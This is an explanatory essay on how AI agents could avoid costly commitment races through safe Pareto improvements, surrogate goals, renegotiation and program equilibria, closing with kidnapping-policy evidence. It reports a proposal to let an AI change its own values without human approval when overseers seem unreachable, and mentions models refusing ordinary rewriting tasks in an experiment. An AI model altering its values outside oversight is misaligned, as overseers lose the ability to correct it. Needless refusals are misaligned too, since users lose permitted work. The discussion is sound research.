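In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, the Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up, and whether to raise an army. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

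| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets invaded if the other has one, so both representatives will raise armies whatever else they do. That leaves the four cells in the top left, which form a game that resembles Chicken. If both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3.

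The countries can improve on this by forbidding their representatives to raise armies and rewarding them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war. To the representatives, the four cells in the bottom right now have the same payoffs as the four in the top left. So if both would have demanded the desert with armies, both should now demand it without them. The representatives get the reward for a war, but the countries get 1 each instead of −3. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before. Each country must give these instructions only on condition that the other does too, since otherwise either could raise an army and invade.

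This conclusion assumes, first, that the representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does and, second, that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak. The second seems reasonable for a program that responds only to payoffs, but a human representative might be more willing to risk a cut in her pay than a real war.

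If the representatives play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one case in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, it is 1. The arrangement's main advantage over an ordinary compromise is that the countries don't need to believe in this equilibrium to accept it.

Sometimes one player can bring about an SPI alone, as with a surrogate goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose which project to work on while sharing a resource that the second robot manages. Whatever the second robot does, the first does better by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it closely, which slows them both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, and have it value each choice of projects as it would if the resource were guarded. The second robot then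 has no reason to guard the resource, and the two choose their projects as they would have before.

### Games with no harmless way to fight

The Demand Game contains a harmless copy of the conflict, but many games don't, and checking whether a large game has an SPI of this kind can be computationally intractable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have looked for SPIs in more games by letting players make other commitments, such as paying each other.

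One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the drivers can share it through payments.

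They agree that each will privately write down "dare" or "swerve", and that the two answers will determine what they do and who pays whom. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average instead of −9. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5 but leaves the drivers' incentives otherwise unchanged, so each should write down what he would have done in the real game.

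This SPI makes conflict less harmful without removing it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can destroy some of their own payoff or sign contracts with outsiders. These contracts pay out according to what the players write down, and with them an SPI exists in almost any game where the players' combined payoff can vary. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's methods, especially payments between players, produced SPIs more often than earlier methods did, and those SPIs were more valuable.

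Others can check some of these promises by watching what happens, without inspecting anyone's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such commitments, such as a promise not to use certain options. A country could see whether its neighbour had broken a promise not to raise an army, although by then it might already be under attack.

### Renegotiating after a clash

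Most games have more than one possible SPI, and the players may prefer different ones. In the threat game, a surrogate goal saves the target 10 on average and gives the threatener nothing. He might refuse to accept the token unless he gets a share of the saving, and the two would then have a new dispute over how to divide it. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. This happens if each assistant expects the other to give way, because the first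 then insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2.

A renegotiation program contains a default program that makes its usual demands. When it meets another renegotiation program, it computes the result of both following their defaults. If that result is wasteful, each program proposes outcomes that are at least as good for both sides. If the proposals overlap, the programs carry out an outcome they both proposed. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The two assistants could still start by insisting on different slots but then settle on slot 3.

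The programs have to propose overlapping outcomes, which looks like the original bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. That lowest payoff is usually what a player would have got by giving in completely, so both owners in the scheduling problem are sure of at least 1.

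Accepting slot 3 doesn't weaken the first assistant's bargaining position. If the second assistant holds out and they end up with slot 3, the second assistant's owner gets 1, the same as if it had accepted slot 1. But if the first assistant were willing to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, the second assistant's owner could expect 2 from holding out, so the second assistant would have less reason to accept slot 1. The first assistant can avoid accepting slot 3 when it could have had slot 1 by adding slot 3 to its proposals only when the second assistant's proposals make that safe.

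In Chicken, the lowest efficient payoff is −1, so renegotiation would replace a crash costing each driver 100 with an outcome costing each no more than 1. The guarantee can also be weak, as with the two AIs dividing 100 units of energy, of which the second can use at most 60. The first gets at least 40 in any efficient division, but the second may get nothing. If they clash, renegotiation guarantees 40 to the first and nothing to the second, and the other 60 units may go to waste. The second AI would still avoid a war that left it worse off than having no energy. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that stronger guarantees aren't available in general, because some beliefs lead players to stop at this point.

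The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for using a renegotiation program, or withdraw better proposals because they added the minimum one. It also assumes that they know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time. If one player moves first, its choice of program might reveal something useful to the other. These conditions are demanding, but the default programs can be as aggressive as the players like. Even two agents committed to opposing ideas of fairness could use renegotiation, provided their commitments allowed it.

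### Whether cheaper conflict invites higher demands

An SPI makes everyone better off if their demands stay the same, but people who expect a conflict to do them less harm may demand more. In ordinary Chicken, each driver goes straight about 4.8% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and expects to lose about 0.05. If an SPI reduced the loss from a crash to 1 and both drivers behaved as before, each would gain about 0.18 on average. But a driver who knows that crashing is no worse for him than swerving risks nothing by going straight. If both reason this way, they crash every time and lose 1 each, so the SPI leaves them worse off.

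A cautious agent may therefore join an SPI only if doing so won't encourage the other side to demand more. Researchers at CLR have proposed two ways to make this condition precise, though they regard both as provisional. Participation independence means an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means it also makes the same demands whatever it believed beforehand about whether the counterpart would take part.

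Renegotiation programs can satisfy the first condition, because each default program makes its demands as if there were no renegotiation. They don't guarantee the second. An owner who expects the other side to renegotiate could write a more aggressive default program from the start. To detect this, the other side would have to know what he would have written if he had expected no renegotiation. DiGiovanni's Clippy likewise couldn't check what Friendly would otherwise have demanded.

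A surrogate goal may help here if the agent adopts it before deciding how to bargain. The agent then minds losing the token as much as it would mind the real harm, so it has no reason to take more risks. If the designer instead sets the agent's demands first, knowing that any threat will target a worthless token, he may tell it to concede nothing.

Oesterheld calls a related problem a justification gap. An SPI is defined only as better than letting representatives play the original game, and the players may have other options. In the Demand Game, Aliceland could reject the SPI and publicly order its representative to raise an army and demand the desert. If Bobbesia saw the order in time and gave way, Aliceland would get 2, more than the 1 it could expect from the SPI in the symmetric equilibrium. Meeting the definition of an SPI is therefore no reason for Aliceland to turn this option down.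 If both countries gave the same order, they would be back in a commitment race.

Renegotiation is partly an attempt to close the gap, because an owner can add it to whatever program he would otherwise have used, including an aggressive one. But it can close the gap only for owners whose aggressive programs would respond to an opponent in the same way whether or not the opponent renegotiates.

Another objection comes from the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, who doubts that the proposal's requirements are often met in practice. He agrees that a surrogate goal isn't meant to make an agent resist threats better, and that it helps only when the agent and the threatener misjudge each other. Oesterheld offered a modest defence, replying that even if the requirements are rarely met, it is easy to construct simple and fairly plausible situations in which SPIs matter a great deal. Companies and governments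 seldom publish binding instructions for their negotiators, so the case for SPIs depends largely on AIs being able to make commitments that people can't.

### Adopting one in time

Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying any tougher defence, such as a commitment never to give in. Threateners might punish the agent for the tougher defence, and they would then target the token. A surrogate goal also does not protect against a threatener who has already committed to harming what the agent values. Agents therefore have a reason to adopt one early, which could bring back a race over timing.

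This race would be safer in one respect, because two agents that both rush to adopt surrogate goals haven't made incompatible commitments and so can't collide as two drivers can. But an agent in a hurry may choose a token that later becomes too easy or too hard to threaten. A threatener could also rush to commit to ignoring surrogate goals unless the target pays him extra. If he and the target each committed before learning what the other had done, he would go on threatening what it really values.

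Agents could also lose the opportunity to use SPIs. Researchers at CLR, which began a research agenda on the subject in 2026, call this danger lock-out. It can happen when an earlier decision has removed an agent's incentive to take part. If a surrogate goal works only when an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, an agent that fixes its demands first may find that nobody trusts those demands.

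Lock-out can also happen when an agent can no longer make the change. Suppose a developer, for safety, forbids its AI to alter its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The CLR researchers suggest an exception that lets the AI adopt one when it can't reach any human. They think this would add very little risk, but it would leave the AI to judge for itself whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether its overseers are really out of reach, and an adversary might try to deceive it about either.

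Critics have asked why AIs powerful enough to cause a catastrophe wouldn't work out SPIs for themselves. The CLR researchers agree that such AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but worry that people or earlier AIs might mistakenly rule SPIs out first. They also aren't sure that general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. They plan to test current models for reasoning that rules out SPIs, and they warn that a clumsy intervention could delay commitments that would have helped.

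Their answer, like the commitment race itself, depends on somebody making an irrevocable choice before understanding it. Anyone who expects capable AIs to avoid such choices has little reason to worry about either problem.

### A test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents based on large language models. They wanted a model to respond to someone who threatened to burn his own money exactly as it would if he threatened to spend the same amount to harm the model's user.

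They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener promises to spend the money on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

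The researchers first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour for the test. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made success trivial, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats. In the instructions, the researchers therefore encouraged a range of responses and told the models to ignore pointless threats. They normally took 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

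They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples, so that it learned to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** they asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, they had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat, then respond to the new version in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
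- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they used the same procedure but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

Just as representatives may take a fake war less seriously than a real one, a model that knows a threat can't hurt its user may be less willing to give in. The three-step method addresses this by having the model decide in a separate conversation, where it sees only an ordinary threat. It therefore responds as usual if the earlier steps have worked.

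To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could prevent money from burning. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
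| Prompting | much worse than the others | a little over 5% if the model reasoned first, over 10% if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9% |
| Three steps | close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

Prompting also had the most side effects on standard tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores didn't drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, but GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that they got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

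The three-step method may have another advantage, though the experiment didn't measure it. A threatener could read the short program that passes messages between conversations, but would still have to trust the model to recognise and translate surrogate threats correctly.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026. The experiment also had no threatener who could choose between burning money and hurting the user, so it shows that a model can treat the two threats alike but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless one. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. That response has no obvious equivalent when the other side is burning its own money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how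 much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

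## Conditional commitments and agreed delays

In a commitment race, an agent gains by going first because its commitment doesn't depend on anyone else's. That advantage might disappear if commitments responded to each other, or if a rule delayed when any commitment became binding.

A player can sometimes help everyone by giving up an option. In Renou's *Commitment games* (2009), each player first restricts its own choices, and the players then choose from what is left. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that this can improve the outcome when a player gives up an option that threatened the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer's robot gives up such an option when it commits not to steal, so its partner can stop guarding the shared resource.

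Giving up options doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5. If you give up the option to defect, the other player does best by defecting, and you get 0. You would instead need to promise to cooperate only if the other player does too.

### Cooperating with a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how to make that promise. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. The program only compares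 two texts, so it avoids the trouble that Gibbard's ampeh-playing robots had in predicting each other.

Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He assumes that the players have agreed on a programming language and that every program eventually stops. Others had similar ideas before him. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge trace the concept to a 1988 article by Howard, and DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a program by McAfee that works in the same way.

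Tennenholtz also proves, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can get when all the others try to hold its payoff down. It is 2 in this Prisoner's Dilemma and −1 in Chicken, because a driver can always swerve when the other goes straight. To sustain an outcome, all the players submit the same program, which plays its owner's part in that outcome and punishes any single player whose program differs.

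So Chicken has one program equilibrium in which both drivers swerve and get 0, and another in which A always goes straight and gets 5 while B gets −1. Letting programs read each other makes a fair outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study conditional commitments of every kind and show that careless ones can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

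In one example, each side in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everybody else. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other side does. Both sides can therefore hire flexible lawyers, who will cooperate with each other.

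Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of actions. Each such game has a single set of possible commitments that lets the players reach, in some equilibrium, any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each player at least its threat-point payoff. Each player can still choose to play the original game without committing.

This goes further than Tennenholtz's result because the players can coordinate their randomness. If the drivers in Chicken randomise separately, their best equal payoff is about 0.04 each, whereas tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average payoff of 2. Kalai and colleagues show how they can hold the toss without a referee. Each driver names a lottery, a fallback action and a number between 0 and 1. If both name the same lottery, their commitments add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide who swerves.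 As long as one driver picks his number at random, the other can't rig the result. If they name different lotteries, each takes his fallback action.

### Choosing the same equilibrium

In Kalai and colleagues' proof, the fallback is the harshest punishment available, which in Chicken means going straight. If two drivers each want a fair lottery but name different ones, both go straight and crash, much as Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over different formulas for fairness.

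A milder punishment is enough in Chicken. If each driver's fallback is to go straight only 3% of the time, neither gains by leaving the arrangement, and drivers who name different lotteries get slightly more than 0 on average instead of −100. This fallback is similar to the chance rule for refusing unfair demands.

Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile, because one extra space in the text makes two copies differ. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls his equilibria "very brittle". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a less brittle kind of program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too.

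A program can also simulate its opponent. Oesterheld designed one in 2019 that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 1%, a program that always defects gets 2.03 on average against Oesterheld's, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs can reach the full range of equilibrium outcomes if they share a source of randomness, but not otherwise.

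These programs can cooperate with partners written in a different style, but their owners still have to aim for compatible outcomes. Kalai and colleagues accept that this takes a lot of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two will probably agree on one if they can talk first. But talking may not be enough when each prefers a different contract. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that research on program games has concentrated on equilibria and neglected what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

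Timing can also matter again. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs without seeing each other's, but if one driver can publish his program before the other writes hers, he will publish one that always goes straight.

### Disclosing facts on conditions

Many clashes come from mistaken beliefs about the other side, so agents could avoid some clashes by showing each other what they know. But disclosure can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries in dispute over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know how strong Country 2's army is.

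Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each country 10, and Country 2 would win 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. So Country 2 expects 60 from war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak. If Country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, it does best to offer 20. If the army is in fact strong, Country 2 refuses the offer and the two countries fight.

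Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point. Country 1 would then offer only 60, which is no better for Country 2 than war, and would also attack the weak point. A strong Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

The solution is for Country 2 to let the inspectors in only if Country 1 has committed to offering 70 to a strong opponent and leaving the weak point alone. If Country 2's army is strong, Country 1 keeps 30 instead of the 20 it would expect from war, and Country 2 gets 70 instead of 60.

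Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) had already extended conditional commitments to players with private information, but only for agreements that give nobody a reason to lie. A weak Country 2 would lie to get 70, so the countries' agreement depends on the inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with conditional disclosure, players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others punished it.

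Country 2 wouldn't need conditions if it could show its army without showing the weak point. A strong country would show its army, and Country 1 would conclude that any country that refused was weak. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), suggests that AIs may not be able to reveal their strength without their weaknesses, because sharing source code or all of a neural network's parameters could expose flaws that others might exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton thought the abilities they assumed were beyond the systems of the time.

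### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang*, a forum post from 2023, proposes a way to deal with agents who have already rushed. It requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent made its commitment. The system has four rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
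2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw the commitment, and it opens the decision afterwards.
3. The decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.
4. An agent may let an earlier commitment depend on its own later one, but the other agent can reject this.

The post's example is a game of Chicken with a delay of one minute. Each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. A second later, Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. With ordinary commitments, they would crash.

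Shortly before the minute is up, Bob submits a decision to withdraw if Alice confirms, and Alice submits a decision to confirm. Once her commitment is binding, they open the decisions, his commitment lapses, and he swerves. Bob could have confirmed too, hoping that Alice would withdraw, but she can't see his decision in time or make hers depend on it. Both know that she was first and that only he can adapt, so he has little reason to expect her to withdraw.

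The fourth rule lets them look for a better deal. Bob might propose that they both stop, that he publicly admit she is the tougher driver, and that he pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. The rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that Bob later confirms the new deal, so she doesn't have to withdraw first and trust him to keep his word.

A delay can start new races, and much of the protocol's detail is there to prevent them.

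| What agents might race to do | How the protocol prevents it |
|---|---|
| End the delay early | Its length is fixed |
| Prove early that they will confirm | Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment |
| Submit a sealed decision at once, as a hint that they will confirm | They have to wait before submitting it |
| Hold out for a better offer until the last second | Offers close some time before the deadline |

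The protocol prevents the crash, but agents still race to register first. The post's author accepts this and aims only to prevent later races. In the version of Chicken used earlier, where the winner gets 5 and the loser −1, two drivers who were equally fast to register would each expect 2, the same as from a coin toss, but a driver who was always slightly faster would always win.

A delay also prevents only the clashes that agents discover before it ends. Kokotajlo's two AIs met many years after they had rewritten themselves, so their commitments would have been binding long before either knew about the other.

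A commenter objected that an agent who expects to be first would prefer a commitment she can't withdraw, so she would make one outside the system. A defender of the protocol replied that she loses nothing by using it, because her commitment still becomes binding before her opponent's. That is true if she can be sure that he will then back down, but he also has a reason to go outside the system, since an irrevocable commitment made elsewhere during the delay could force her to withdraw. The author hopes that committing through the system would be so much easier or more credible that nobody would bother with alternatives, but admits that this would take an enormous amount of cooperation.

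Agents inside the system could also abuse it. One might confirm clashing commitments on purpose to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this but would also destroy good reputations. An agent might also announce its decision and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it. The public would then know the decision early, but only the intermediary could prove it, so the rule about cancelling wouldn't apply. The proposal leaves both problems open.

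### Deals that bind only when everyone agrees

Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on artificial agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each decides whether to commit to the whole plan. If everyone commits, the environment enforces it. If anyone declines, they all act freely. An agent doesn't have to reveal its code or how it makes decisions.

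During training, each agent accounts for how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. Some versions also penalise proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if all had acted independently.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they defected when they had no deal. Agents trained independently, without any way to commit, ended up defecting every time. Agents that could offer each other payments did too, apparently because nobody had designed suitable contracts for them. The results are averages over ten training runs.

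A harder game had 16 rounds. In each round, one player could give up 1 so that the other gained 2, but no deal covering a single round helped both players. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agents commit to several rounds at once, and the agents learned to take turns. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents approved the joint plan more than 99% of the time when training included the penalty.

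The trained agents weren't easy to exploit. They rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other player defected, but accepted plans that exploited that player. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because one agent can't make a deal alone.

These results are encouraging evidence that agents can find deals, but we can learn little from them about commitment races, because no agent could bind itself before the negotiation or commit to punishing a refusal. The games also treat all players alike, which makes an equal deal easy to identify. A better test would let agents bind themselves early and give them reasons to disagree about what is fair.

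### Committing before looking

The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) wouldn't need a special protocol. An agent mainly has to commit before it simulates the others and reads their commitments. Until then it can think for as long as it likes, up to the distant point where it has thought so much that others can no longer simulate it. Two careful agents would therefore both choose moderate demands and commit to them before looking at each other's commitments.

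They might still ask for slightly too much. In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. The second penalty punishes the other side for its punishment, and each round triggers a smaller one, until both end up with 47%.

Under this rule, small mistakes lead to small losses, but the loss is three times the amount by which the combined demands exceed 100%. If both sides demanded 55%, each would get 35%, and if both demanded two thirds, neither would get anything. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

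By 13 April, the author was less confident but still gave the plan a 75% chance of working. The plan works only if each agent can think clearly about its own commitment without accidentally imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Demski's and Soto's arguments about logical time suggest this is a serious difficulty, since an agent can learn a lot about an opponent just by thinking about the game.

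On 16 April, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent committed to refusing unfair demands could add an exception for any opponent that irrevocably committed to its demand with no idea that the agent would make such an exception. This would spare the agent a damaging fight, and it seems not to encourage such demands, because the exception excludes any opponent it influenced. But if agents generally reason this way, an opponent that commits in ignorance will get what it demands, so committing before thinking is again an advantage.

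A commenter suggested refusing such an opponent to discourage the decision that created it, much as Samin would refuse to swerve for a boulder that somebody had set rolling. If many unfair agents disguised themselves as mindless ones, others would learn to suspect every agent that seemed mindless. The author thought this might be a better account, but noted that the refusal would somehow have to influence agents too simple to predict it. Even simple agents might predict it if both sides' decisions rested on some of the same simple reasoning.

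The author still thought that the rule for dividing the pie could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster, a much weaker claim than the one in the title. The proposal was weak because each agent had a reason to make an exception to a policy that would be good for everyone to follow. *Boomerang* has the same weakness if agents can gain by committing outside its system.

### What the agents must already share

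Every arrangement here needs common rules, whether a programming language, a list of lotteries or a register of commitments. Agreeing on them is also a form of bargaining, because a fast agent will prefer a register that favours whoever commits first, while a slow one will prefer a lottery. *Boomerang* therefore recommends adopting the protocol before agents know which of them it would favour.

The agents also have to verify each other's commitments. An agent has to confirm that its opponent will run the program it submitted, and may also need to know that the opponent hasn't bound itself elsewhere. The second is harder to establish, because inspecting the submitted program can't rule out a secret contract.

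Finally, the agents must not have committed already. A conditional program can't influence a driver who has already locked his steering wheel, and even a renegotiation program can't help an agent whose earlier commitment rules out renegotiation.

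## Evidence from people, states and current AI systems

A policy of refusing threats can deter only threateners who know about it, believe it and would lose something if the target refused. Governments that won't bargain with kidnappers have been testing these conditions for decades, and victims of online extortion have been doing so more recently.

### Refusing to bargain with kidnappers

In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats and a Belgian official hostage in Khartoum. It demanded the release of prisoners in several countries, including the man who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon said at a press conference that the government could not and would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news, and within hours they killed all three men.

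Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts how Nixon's answer to a question about the kidnapping in Khartoum became general U.S. policy. Nixon had made a public commitment on the spot, too late to deter those kidnappers, so it could only discourage later ones.

Brian Michael Jenkins had begun studying hostage cases the year before at RAND, a research organisation, because the State Department wanted advice on negotiating. His team found little evidence that refusing concessions prevented kidnappings. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay refused, and Argentina's government also refused, though companies there paid enormous ransoms. Kidnappings had declined in all three by the mid-1970s, mainly, it seems, because the governments had destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally.

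Jenkins gives several reasons why refusal might not deter kidnappers. A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of these and probably didn't know American policy. Unknown kidnappers carried out another 118. Most appear to have been criminals after money, who don't care whether it comes from a government, a family or an employer.

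Terrorists can also gain from a kidnapping without winning any concession. They get publicity or use the hostages as shields against bombing. Some make demands they know the government will reject, so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government. In the threat game, a refusal always leaves the threatener worse off than if he had stayed away, but that isn't true of these kidnappers.

Kidnappers may not believe a government's policy of refusing to trade for hostages. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some were released, but the kidnappers took more people so that they still had hostages to trade. Even a government that does refuse to trade has trouble proving it, because some terrorists seem to have assumed that rescues and escapes were disguised deals. A stated policy is therefore a much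 weaker commitment than removing the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

### Whether refusal reduced kidnappings

Simple counts of victims don't suggest that refusal works. In the same database, the United States and the United Kingdom, which have the clearest policies of refusal, have the most victims, while France and Germany, widely thought to pay, have fewer. The database lists 149 kidnapping cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. But these counts don't account for how many citizens each country has in dangerous places. If kidnappers took 20 of the 10,000 Americans in a region and 8 of its 2,000 French residents, there would be more American victims even though each French resident ran twice the risk.

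Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied how kidnappings changed over time for three groups of countries. They used a statistical model to estimate the rate of kidnappings and to find dates when that rate shifted. They concluded that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

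The table shows how often kidnappers obtained concessions, according to the figures that Jenkins takes from their study. The last two groups overlap.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for hostages from the countries with a reputation for paying. Other governments made some of these concessions, and the secret arms sales probably account for others. Even after 2001, kidnappers of Americans still succeeded about 10% of the time. So the study mostly compares a success rate of about 10% with one of over 20%, and it can't show what would happen if kidnappers never got anything.

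A group that grows stronger might both take more hostages and bargain harder, so concessions and kidnappings could rise together even if neither caused the other. Geography is another complication because, as Jenkins points out, al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa operated in former French territory, where continental Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons.

Two other studies found no sign that kidnappers prefer victims whose governments pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* covers 1,185 Western hostages held by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016, and attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. In a 2015 study, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the US Military Academy at West Point concluded that jihadist groups often take whoever is within reach. Jenkins thinks reconciling these findings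 with those of Brandt and colleagues will take more detailed work.

A hostage's nationality seems to affect what happens after capture. According to New America, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that these groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

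These figures allow a rough estimate of how many more hostages die when a government refuses to pay. If kidnappers took 100 Americans and killed 47%, 47 would die. If the government began to pay, and kidnappings rose by 87% while the death rate fell to 12%, about 22 of 187 hostages would die. Paying would have to make kidnappings almost four times as common before it led to more deaths than refusing.

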